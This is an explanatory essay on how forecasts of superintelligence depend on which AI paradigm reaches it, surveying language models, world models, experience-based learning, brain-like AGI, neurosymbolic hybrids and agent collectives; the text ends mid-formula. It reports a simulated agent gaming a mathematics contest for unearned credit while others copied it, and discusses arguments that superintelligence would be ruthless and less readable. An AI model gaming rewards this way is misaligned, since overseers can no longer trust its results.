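# How forecasts of superintelligence depend on the kind of AI that reaches it

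## Why the kind of AI changes the forecast

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large groups of human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but governments, companies and safety researchers try to forecast whether it would share human goals, how much computing power it would take and how much warning there would be. Most of these forecasts start from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. That works if superintelligence is a much better language model, but if it comes from a different method, possibly one that nobody has invented, much of what people have learned about language models may not apply to it.

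*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is superhuman only at one board game doesn't count. The paper uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person.

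In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes instead defines superintelligence more by the ability to figure things out than by knowledge. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in capability.) Byrnes is a safety researcher who studies what AI built on the brain's principles would be like. A superintelligence in his sense might never have come across cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading it would understand the subject better than any human expert. The two definitions mostly cover the same systems, but the difference in emphasis matters because today's language models know an enormous amount and do nearly all of their lasting learning before anyone uses them.

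### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that would have made the last output slightly less wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers come to detect faces, without a programmer having specified either.

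Companies keep most of the details of their best models private. But with *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models, so anyone can follow a model's development from start to finish. The larger model has 32 billion weights.

It began with pretraining. The team gathered web pages, academic papers and computer code, and trained the network on 5.5 trillion tokens of it (a token is a word or a piece of one). The task was always the same: given the text so far, predict the next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that such training maximises as

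Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the weights. The sum is high when the network gave a high probability to the words that somebody in fact wrote. If the text runs "the capital of France is", weights that make "Paris" likely score better than weights that make "Rome" likely. Truth and helpfulness appear nowhere in the formula, except so far as the people who wrote the text were truthful and helpful.

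Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that a pretrained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. Olmo then went through two shorter stages, one heavy on mathematics, code and examples of instructions, the other on long documents. Pretraining and these two stages took about 47 days in total.

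The team then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the version called Olmo 3 Think, the examples contained long written-out reasoning followed by an answer, and the model learned to respond in the same way. The team then trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make it more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Many developers do something similar through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's outputs, the developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and they then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as rules.

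Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The last training stage of Olmo 3 Think used RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which much of the reward comes from an automatic check. The model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and a program compares the result with that answer and returns a score. Training maximises the average score. The model doesn't need to be shown a good solution, and any route to the right answer will do. Pretraining is quite different because it trains the network to match what a person wrote.

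The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. A leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When someone asks the finished model a question, it writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Companies usually combine such a model with other software, such as web search, filters and tools for acting on a computer, and the resulting product can do much that the model alone can't.

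Developers currently pretrain a large neural network on human-made data, then fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning. The balance between these stages is shifting. Pretraining took up most of Olmo's schedule, but Genewein and colleagues report that at the leading companies the later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Even the assumption that a future AI will be "like today's models" is therefore slightly vague.

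### Paradigm, architecture, model

A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a learning algorithm, a training signal and a source of competence. The current recipe is one such paradigm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a very different one from the 1970s, in which researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the replies into hundreds of if-then rules. The program's competence came from what doctors could put into words, so it lacked any knowledge they couldn't express. Anyone who had forecast the future of AI from that program would have expected machines that followed explicit rules and lacked intuitive judgment about individual cases.

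An architecture is narrower than a paradigm. It is the way a network's parts are arranged and connected. Almost all leading language models use the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network weigh how much each part of the input matters for the word it is processing. A developer could replace the transformer and stay in the same paradigm by keeping the rest of the recipe. A transformer trained only by trial and error, without any human text, would belong to a different paradigm.

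A model is one set of trained weights. The Olmo team made three models from a single base model. The first writes out its reasoning, the second answers briefly without doing so, and the third went straight from pretraining to RL. They behave differently even though they share an architecture and a paradigm.

The distinction between improving the current paradigm and replacing it is not sharp. Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the current paradigm, such as longer memory, from paradigm shifts, and they would count a completely new architecture as a shift. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander treats the distinction more as a matter of size, with deep learning a bigger discovery than the transformer and the language model. This vagueness is acceptable as long as forecasters state which changes their forecasts allow for.

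### The argument

The reason that any of this matters for prediction fits in four steps.

1. An AI system's behaviour comes from the process that trained it.
2. Different training processes produce different behaviour.
3. Nobody knows which process will reach superintelligence.
4. So a forecast drawn from one process is conditional: it holds if that process is the one that gets there.

There is good evidence that even modest changes in training can change how a model behaves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that reasoned well but whose output was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the mixing arose because the base model had learned from several languages, chiefly English and Chinese. The team collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, trained on those, and then applied RL with language consistency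 as one of its aims. Whether a person can follow a model's reasoning is among safety researchers' main concerns, and here it depended on a choice made partway through training.

A larger change in training can change an AI's behavior more. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days it beat the original by 100 games to 0 and had come up with new moves. Removing the human examples therefore changed how the program played, but Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so the result doesn't show that self-play would work for running a company.

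In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) points out that "AI" covers language models, game-playing agents and A*, a decades-old method for finding routes through a network. He writes that expecting two of these to behave alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

Different processes tend to produce different behaviour, but they don't always. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both get 56 for seven times eight, though they work it out differently. When a task has one right answer, competent systems will give it however they learned. Their behaviour can differ in whatever the task leaves open, which for a superintelligence includes most of what people worry about.

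Informed people disagree about which process will reach superintelligence. The current recipe is a serious candidate. Genewein and colleagues list its feats of 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also give theoretical reasons to think that the paradigm could reach superintelligence without hitting a fundamental barrier, though they call these reasons "neither complete nor conclusive". Yet they report a fairly broad consensus that the recipe as it stands won't reach even human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to retain what it learns after release. Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever people add to them, but says that he could be wrong. The question is still open, which is all the argument requires.

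Suppose a researcher who has studied language models for years is 90% sure that people will be able to read a superintelligent one's reasoning. The argument above doesn't show that 90% is too high, but the estimate covers only superintelligent language models. The chance for superintelligence in general also depends on which other kinds of AI might become superintelligent and how readable their reasoning would be.

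### Where the paradigm drops out

The kind of AI changes a forecast about a property of superintelligence only if that property differs between kinds. For example, any AI that runs on digital computers consists of data, which people can duplicate exactly, so the forecast that a digital superintelligence could exist in many identical copies doesn't depend on how it is trained.

It is less clear that the kind of AI changes forecasts about its goals. Byrnes thinks that the paradigm matters, but his 2026 essay argues that superintelligence would be ruthless by default whether or not it comes from language models. In his view, an AI can do impressive things either by imitating people, which is where he thinks language models get nearly all their ability, or by being a consequentialist, which searches for actions that bring about an outcome it prefers. He argues that imitation can't carry an AI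 far beyond what humans already know, so either language models will stall and a consequentialist successor will overtake them, or somebody will turn language models into consequentialists. He expects the former, but says that which one happens "hardly matters" for whether superintelligence would be ruthless.

That is a legitimate way to escape the condition, but it depends on its premises. One commenter on the essay replied that a language model pushed toward consequentialism might keep human-like goals because it started by imitating humans. If so, the answer differs between the two routes, and the forecast still depends on the paradigm.

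### What is at stake

Five properties turn up in most forecasts of superintelligence, and each could plausibly come out differently under a different paradigm.

A language model learns to produce what people would write, and in the process picks up some human manners and motives. An AI that learned only from reward would not pick them up this way.

A supervisor can read some of the reasoning of today's reasoning models because they work through problems partly in ordinary language. AlphaGo Zero's training contained no language, so there was no text to inspect.

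**Learning after release.** A model with fixed weights is more or less the same in use as it was in testing. Byrnes expects AIs in the next paradigm to keep learning. If he is right, an AI could fail a test for a dangerous skill and learn it later.

**Computing needs.** Training GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took around 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will reach human level with a thousandth of that, on something like one gaming graphics card. His guess is bold and rests on disputed opinions about what the brain computes. If superintelligence needs giant data centres, a government can find the handful of organisations able to build it, but if Byrnes is right, there would be tens of thousands of such organisations all over the world.

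**Speed of takeoff.** Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario built on language models, puts millions of person-years of research between early, impressive AI and superintelligence. Byrnes estimates that a new paradigm would need 0 to 30 person-years, and that takeoff would last two years or less, conceivably a single week.

Knowing the paradigm wouldn't settle all of these. Even assuming Byrnes is right about a new paradigm, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a slower takeoff, because early versions would be weak and inefficient, developers would combine them with language models, and somebody with a large cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training record that going from skilled human play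 to strongly superhuman play takes roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. That seems a fair objection to the most extreme version of the story, in which everything happens in one training run. So each of the five needs its own forecast within each paradigm, with its own uncertainty.

### An assumption that people grant and then forget

Hardly anyone in the field denies that methods might change. Yet in 2025 Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He wrote that when many of them are asked directly whether algorithms or training might change in important ways before then, they reply "Oh yes, of course that's possible", but they answer any other question about the future of AI as if no such change were coming.

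The 95% figure is his impression. To support it, he names the leading companies and institutes. He also reports that he opened the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, and scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that wasn't about today's language models and didn't assume they would scale up continuously. Twenty posts from one site on one day is a small sample, and what people work on is a poor guide to what they believe. A researcher may study language models because they are the only capable systems available for experiments. Some, like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, have deliberately chosen to assume current methods and have defended that choice.

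The habit is easier to check for in a single forecast than across a whole field. A reader can suppose that superintelligence came from something other than a language model and ask whether the forecaster would still make the same prediction. If not, the forecast contained an unstated assumption about design. Many researchers now regard predictions from the 2010s as refuted by how language models turned out, and the same check applies to that judgment.

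Byrnes's forecasts also depend on the kind of AI, but he states which kind he is assuming. They concern brain-like AGI, by which he means a future AI that uses the human brain's learning methods, with an explicit reward function and a learned model of the world. The commenter who disputed his takeoff speeds added that even if superintelligence comes from something very unlike a language model, it probably won't be brain-like AGI. Many other designs are also unlike language models, so a forecast about brain-like AGI is as conditional as a forecast about language models.

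## State how different the future system is assumed to be

A forecast that begins "assuming a new paradigm" is too vague, because the phrase could mean a language model that keeps learning after release or a machine that was never trained on human language. Today's models are much better evidence about the first than about the second. So before predicting anything else, a forecaster should say how much the assumed design differs from current ones and what stays the same.

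### Four sizes of change

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests measuring how different a future AGI would be from today's language models by the most recent ancestor they would share. He arranges the discoveries that led to language models as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. All current chatbots share a recent ancestor, while a chatbot and a 2012 program for labelling photographs are related only through the deep learning of around 2010.

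Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He places Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, among those who think the field was mistaken to turn to transformers and language models. On that view, AGI may still be a kind of deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The brain is a decent reason to expect neural networks, but it shows only that a neural network can be generally intelligent, and other designs might be too.

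Discovery dates are a rough guide to behaviour. Training on human feedback is one of the youngest branches of the tree, yet it helped turn programs that continued any text into assistants that answer questions. The tree also puts the transformer and the language model on the same branch, although a developer could have either without the other. A different architecture that learned to predict the same text would probably pick up many of the same habits from it. For forecasting, it is more useful to go by where the system gets its abilities:

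1. The current recipe made larger. Developers use more data, more computing power and more RL, with the same stages and the same kind of network.
2. The recipe with an altered architecture or memory. The model still gets most of its abilities from predicting human-made data, but its parts fit together differently or it can store what it learns after release.
3. Deep learning with a different source of competence. A large network still learns through many small corrections to its weights, but its abilities come mainly from something other than human-made data, such as trial and error.
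4. Something outside deep learning. Much of the ability comes from explicit programs, rules or search.

A sensible definition of "language-model AI" covers any system that first pretrains on large amounts of data about the world, including language, and then goes through fine-tuning, RL or both. This includes systems with an altered training recipe but excludes those whose competence comes from a different source.

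Some cases fall close to the boundary. A language model that remembers its user's preferences is still a language model, but one that gets most of its abilities from a growing bank of memories has a different source of competence, even though every component is familiar. The order of learning matters too. Today's models learn a great deal about the world before anyone trains them to act, whereas another design might learn to pursue goals first and learn about the world along the way. Advanced AIs might also build a successor by setting its weights directly, for example to give it a knowledge of law without training it on law books. That possibility doesn't fit anywhere on the scale, so a forecaster who has it in mind should simply describe it.

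A small step on the scale can have a large effect on a particular forecast. For example, a network with recurrent depth passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This doesn't change the source of its competence, but it moves some of its reasoning out of readable text.

### World models that predict abstractions

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left because he considers language models a dead end and wants to build "world models" instead. A world model is the part of an AI that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the AI took a certain action.

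LeCun's version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicted video pixel by pixel would have to guess the position of every leaf on a tree in the background. A JEPA compresses each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next frame. In simplified form, training minimises

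‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system observes now, a is the action it takes, y is what it observes next, E is the network that makes embeddings, and P is the network that predicts them. The quantity is small when the predicted embedding is close to the real one. Unfortunately it is also zero if E turns every frame into the same list of numbers, which makes the predictions perfect and useless. Designers therefore have to add a constraint. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, requires the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

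To plan, such a system predicts the embedding that each possible action it considers would lead to, and picks the action with the best predicted result. Its behaviour depends on the goal it is given and on how accurate its predictions are. At least one such system, LeWAM, still uses imitation too. It learns from recorded actions what a plausible move looks like, and uses this to choose which actions to evaluate.

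Most results so far come from real or simulated robots. According to Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before. LeWAM raised the success rate of JEPAs from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. It also planned 32 times faster. This is quick progress, but the system still fails at more than half of the longer tasks, which are far simpler than anything a superintelligence would have to do. LeCun's larger plan has one system that watches the world and another that acts in it and learns from the consequences, and each helps train the other. AMI has shown little of this in public. At a conference in September 2026, its vice president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model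 companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

Companies also use "world model" for systems much closer to a language model. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that the company pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It generates what comes next, producing up to a minute of video, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more computing power. On the scale above, Atlas is roughly the current approach with different data and an altered architecture, while a JEPA that learned mainly by acting would get its competence from a different source.

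A language model may contain a world model that nobody designed. Transformer recounts that in 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never saw a board, but its internal activity came to represent one. In a later experiment, transformer models learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost flawlessly, yet the map they had formed internally was full of nonsensical routes. So a forecaster who assumes an AI "with a world model" should say whether its designers built the model in or it emerged in training, since an emergent one may be wrong in ways the AI's performance doesn't reveal.

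### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't go far beyond them. They propose instead an agent that learns mostly from the results of its own actions.

What an AI can discover depends on where its reward comes from. Suppose an AI writes cake recipes. If an expert scores each recipe by reading it, the AI can't discover one that is better than the expert realises, but it can if people bake the cake and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of signal a grounded reward. Their other examples include exam results for a language tutor, and heart rate, sleep and step counts for a fitness assistant.

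No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines several measurements into one reward, depending on the user's goal. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimisation, in which the agent maximises the grounded reward while a slower process changes that reward to improve user satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could thus steer a large amount of independent learning.

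Silver and Sutton also want the agent to carry its memory through a single stream of experience that lasts for years, whereas a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. The agent would accept short-term losses for long-term gains, and would plan with a world model. For example, a health assistant would predict how a gym or a health podcast would change the user's heart rate and sleep before recommending either, then correct its model once it saw what happened. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for such reasoning, and expect agents to find more efficient ones.

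Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking every step. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The thousandfold increase in proofs supports the claim that experience can outgrow human data, but mathematics is a favorable case because software can check the results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems, which mastered chess, Go and many video games, never moved from simulations with precise rewards to messier real-world problems.

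The paper proposes a smaller departure from current AI than Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, does. It treats language models' growing use of RL as the start of the transition, and it allows an agent to call on a language model while planning. A developer could get there by changing the current recipe gradually, with experience at some point overtaking human data as the main source of competence. Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a "superlearner", which Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a system without pretraining or imitation that discovers everything for itself, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin are investors in the company, so their account is a good guide to what it intends to build but not to whether it will succeed.

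Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation and hired three of Silver's former colleagues from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Transformer notes that Ineffable has no product and probably won't for some time. The main evidence that its approach could work is still AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and other games without studying games played by humans.

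Sutton is working on a different version. He left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that learning should never stop. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent believes is an approximation that needs constant updating. For the same reason, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

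Networks that keep learning are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites old. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm his group developed. The goal, not yet reached, is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes's candidate also learns from reward, but he is specific about where its design comes from. He argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the brain learns by a kind of model-based RL that AI researchers have yet to invent, and that somebody may eventually work out the algorithm and run it on chips. ("Model-based" means that the system learns a world model and uses it to plan.)

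In his account, the cortex starts out knowing nothing and builds a world model by predicting the next sensory input. The evolutionarily older hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward, using innate rules under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a form of what researchers call actor-critic learning. The actor proposes thoughts and actions, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic improves by comparing its estimates with what happens, and the standard formula for its error is

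δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action, r is the reward received, V(s′) is the estimate afterwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the critic estimates a total reward of 5, then a reward of 1 arrives and the critic estimates that 6 more will follow. Ignoring the discount, δ is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. Because the result was better than estimated, the critic raises its estimate for similar situations and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out this kind of learning in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system does something very similar.

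The critic can also evaluate actions that the system has only imagined, which is how the system plans. A person does roughly this when they think of going for a walk, like the idea and get up. The reward function shapes the critic's evaluations, so it is the ultimate source of the system's goals. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and whether they could write one that makes it care about people is a separate dispute.

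Byrnes's system, like Silver and Sutton's agent, would keep learning for as long as it ran, so it would have no equivalent of a release day when training ends. But Silver and Sutton believe that current technology with the right algorithms is already a sufficient foundation, while Byrnes thinks a discovery is still needed.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Human brains are good evidence that one is possible, because whatever algorithm they run can evidently invent language and build an economy from scratch. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's description of that algorithm. He says that most evolutionary psychologists, and people who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, would reject the claim that it learns from scratch. If they are right, a system that copies the brain's methods might need a lot of built-in or pretrained knowledge, and could be more like current AI systems than he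 expects.

### Neurosymbolic hybrids

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field in the 1970s, works with explicit rules and concepts. A neurosymbolic system combines these with a neural network. Unreasonable Labs is one company trying this. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares a language model to a very dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data but will always have holes. He thinks human minds come up with new ideas by continually rearranging a graph of concepts, and that a language model with fixed weights needs a symbolic component to do the same.

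Unreasonable's main demonstration is a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet. Its system proposed giving the sheet a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that they thought looked similar. Scientists have been publishing papers on butterfly-wing structures for decades, so the sheet isn't much evidence that Unreasonable's system can do something language models can't.

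Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and removed the neural network. Their program, AlexNot, solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and must work out the next case. AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces all the examples. It varies its candidate programs and keeps the better ones, much as evolution does, while a set of hand-written pattern detectors guides the search. A person can read every step of the resulting program.

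AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the benchmark's second version, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Large commercial language models score much higher, at much greater cost. The experiment shows that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar problems with almost no computing power, but Case and Danger don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

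The most impressive hybrids are built around a language model. Genewein and colleagues point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs, other software tests them, and the next round starts from the best ones. Such systems have found new mathematical constructions and improved the circuits of chips in production. Most of their knowledge still comes from pretraining, so they belong with the altered recipe. A forecaster who writes "neurosymbolic" could therefore mean almost anything from a language model with a proof checker to a program with no neural network.

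### Large collectives of agents

A superintelligence might also be an organisation of many AIs, none of which is superintelligent. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, and Genewein and colleagues expect human-level agents could combine in the same way. They discuss agents dividing up work through a market, with prices and auctions, or following a central plan. Human organisations need layers of managers because people can talk to only a few others at a time, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

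The members of the collective might be ordinary language models that get their abilities from training as usual, but the collective as a whole needn't have been trained. Its behaviour would depend on how its members share information and what the organisation rewards, and its memory could be whatever the agents write down for one another.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much identical agents would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but today's AI "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, and much of their gain as a group comes from working in parallel. Some such groups are already useful, including a system in which agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs.

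Groups of agents can also behave in ways that are hard to predict from a single member. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents objected, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before any human had read the complaints. The underlying model stayed the same, so a forecast about a collective should state how many agents it has and how they interact, as well as whether it uses "current methods".

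### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, collectives of agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, keeps the same four. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others. All four start at AGI, so they do not specify what kind of AI reaches it.

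Even a forecast that extends the scaling trend assumes that developers will keep changing how they build and train models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three annual factors: chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need only a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down. The algorithmic factor comes largely from many small changes to how models are built and trained.

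The paper's section on paradigm shifts distinguishes them from "evolutions", which are changes that a large research community is already pursuing with leading models. Examples are near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and better training for agents. A "shift" is more dramatic and harder to foresee, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. The paper suggests that a shift is likely when the current approach reaches its limits. Such a shift might involve, for example, brain-inspired or analog hardware, pretraining based on RL, or explicit world models.

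Some changes fall on both sides of this distinction. The section later discusses internal world models as part of the evolution of current methods, along with Mamba, an architecture that could replace the transformer's attention mechanism. This makes sense if the distinction is about how many people are working on something, but then a "paradigm shift" can become an "evolution" simply by becoming popular, without any change in what the resulting AI would be like. Genewein and colleagues also say that predicting true shifts is "near impossible" and devote most of the section to evolutions. The source of a system's competence is a more stable criterion for predicting its behaviour.

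Recursive self-improvement doesn't specify a design. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. In the "genetic" one, AIs rewrite the code and hardware designs of their successors, so the resulting system could fall anywhere on the scale. In the "memetic" one, AIs produce proofs, software and other material that later AIs learn from. The design can stay fixed, as it did when AlphaZero learned from its own games. In the "cooperative" one, agents specialise, which saves resources, and the group uses the savings to grow and specialise further. Someone who expects language models to improve themselves into superintelligence should therefore say whether the result would still be a language model.

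### The candidates and the properties at stake

These designs lead to different expectations about the five properties that most forecasts of superintelligence are about. "Open" means the design alone doesn't determine what to expect.

| Candidate | Size of change | Human manners and motives | Readable reasoning | Learning after release | Computing needs | Speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
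| Larger language model | Same recipe | Learned from human text | Partly, in the chain of thought | Little | Very large | Tied to growth in computing power and research |
| Language model with new architecture or memory | Altered recipe | Mostly learned from human text | Depends on the alteration | Possible | Open | Open |
| JEPA world model | Different source of competence | Few, unless designers add them | Plans consist of embeddings, not text | Intended | Open | Open |
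| Ineffable's superlearner | Different source of competence | None from imitation | No reason to expect human language | Central to the design | Open; needs vast experience | Open |
| Brain-like AGI | Different source of competence, with an undiscovered algorithm | Depend on the reward function | Not by default | Constant | Very small, in Byrnes's estimate | Two years or less, in Byrnes's estimate |
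| Neurosymbolic hybrid | From altered recipe to outside deep learning | Depend on how much a language model contributes | Symbolic part readable | Possible, by adding rules or concepts | Tiny for AlexNot, large with a language model | Open |
| Collective of language models | Any; possibly none | Members' own, modified by group incentives | Messages readable if in ordinary language, but numerous | Through shared records | Grows with the number of agents | Limited by available chips and coordination |

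## Judge whether current methods are enough

People who disagree about whether language models are enough often have different goals in mind. Current methods might be enough to automate AI research, to match people across the whole range of mental work, or to reach superintelligence. A forecaster should give each goal its own probability, since someone can consistently think that language models will automate AI research but never become superintelligent.

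Current methods can't be more likely to reach superintelligence than to reach either automated AI research or human-level generality, because a superintelligence could do AI research and almost anything else that people can do. Either of the two lesser goals could be the more likely one, at least if human-level generality means matching the median person, as it does for Genewein and colleagues. The median person can't do AI research, and an AI that can might be very bad at other things.

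Whether current methods are enough also depends on what counts as success. Transformer mentions a speculation that superintelligence needs a new paradigm, but that AI might invent it instead of people. Language models would then have led to superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. For predicting how a superintelligence would behave, current methods wouldn't count as enough, because the superintelligence would be a different kind of AI.

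### Growth in computing power

Language models have improved as developers trained them with more computing power, and Transformer sees little hard evidence that this will stop soon. The supply is also growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor in their estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute is uncertain, and that the uncertainties compound. They consider tenfold conservative, and cite one estimate in which algorithms alone improve sixfold a year instead of threefold. On the other hand, investors might stop spending more each year. Small changes to the factors make a large difference within three years:

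| Assumption | Chips × spending × algorithms | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' factors | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25 times | about 1,400 times |
| Algorithms improve sixfold | 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 | 22.5 times | about 11,000 times |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 × 1 × 3 | 4.5 times | about 90 times |

Even the lowest figure is a lot of growth. But the algorithmic factor measures how much computation a program needs to match the performance of an earlier program. Researchers estimated it partly from the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The factor is a good measure of how fast existing abilities get cheaper. For example, if the cost of computation falls to a quarter of its level each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. The factor is a much worse guide to whether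 more computation will produce abilities that no model has yet.

Scaling laws, formulas relating computing power to performance, have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, though some have broken down. Tenfold annual growth in compute would produce steady progress if each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, but explosive progress if abilities grow in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which is right, and they think the current paradigm may "equally" reach its limits by the end of the decade. They suggest that developers could get around a shortage of good data by having models generate their own through interaction. That might work, but a system that learned mostly this way would depart from the current paradigm.

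The trend in computing power is good evidence that language models will be considerably more capable in a few years, but weak evidence about superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent language model would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has given the most dramatic evidence in favour of current methods. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function

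ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

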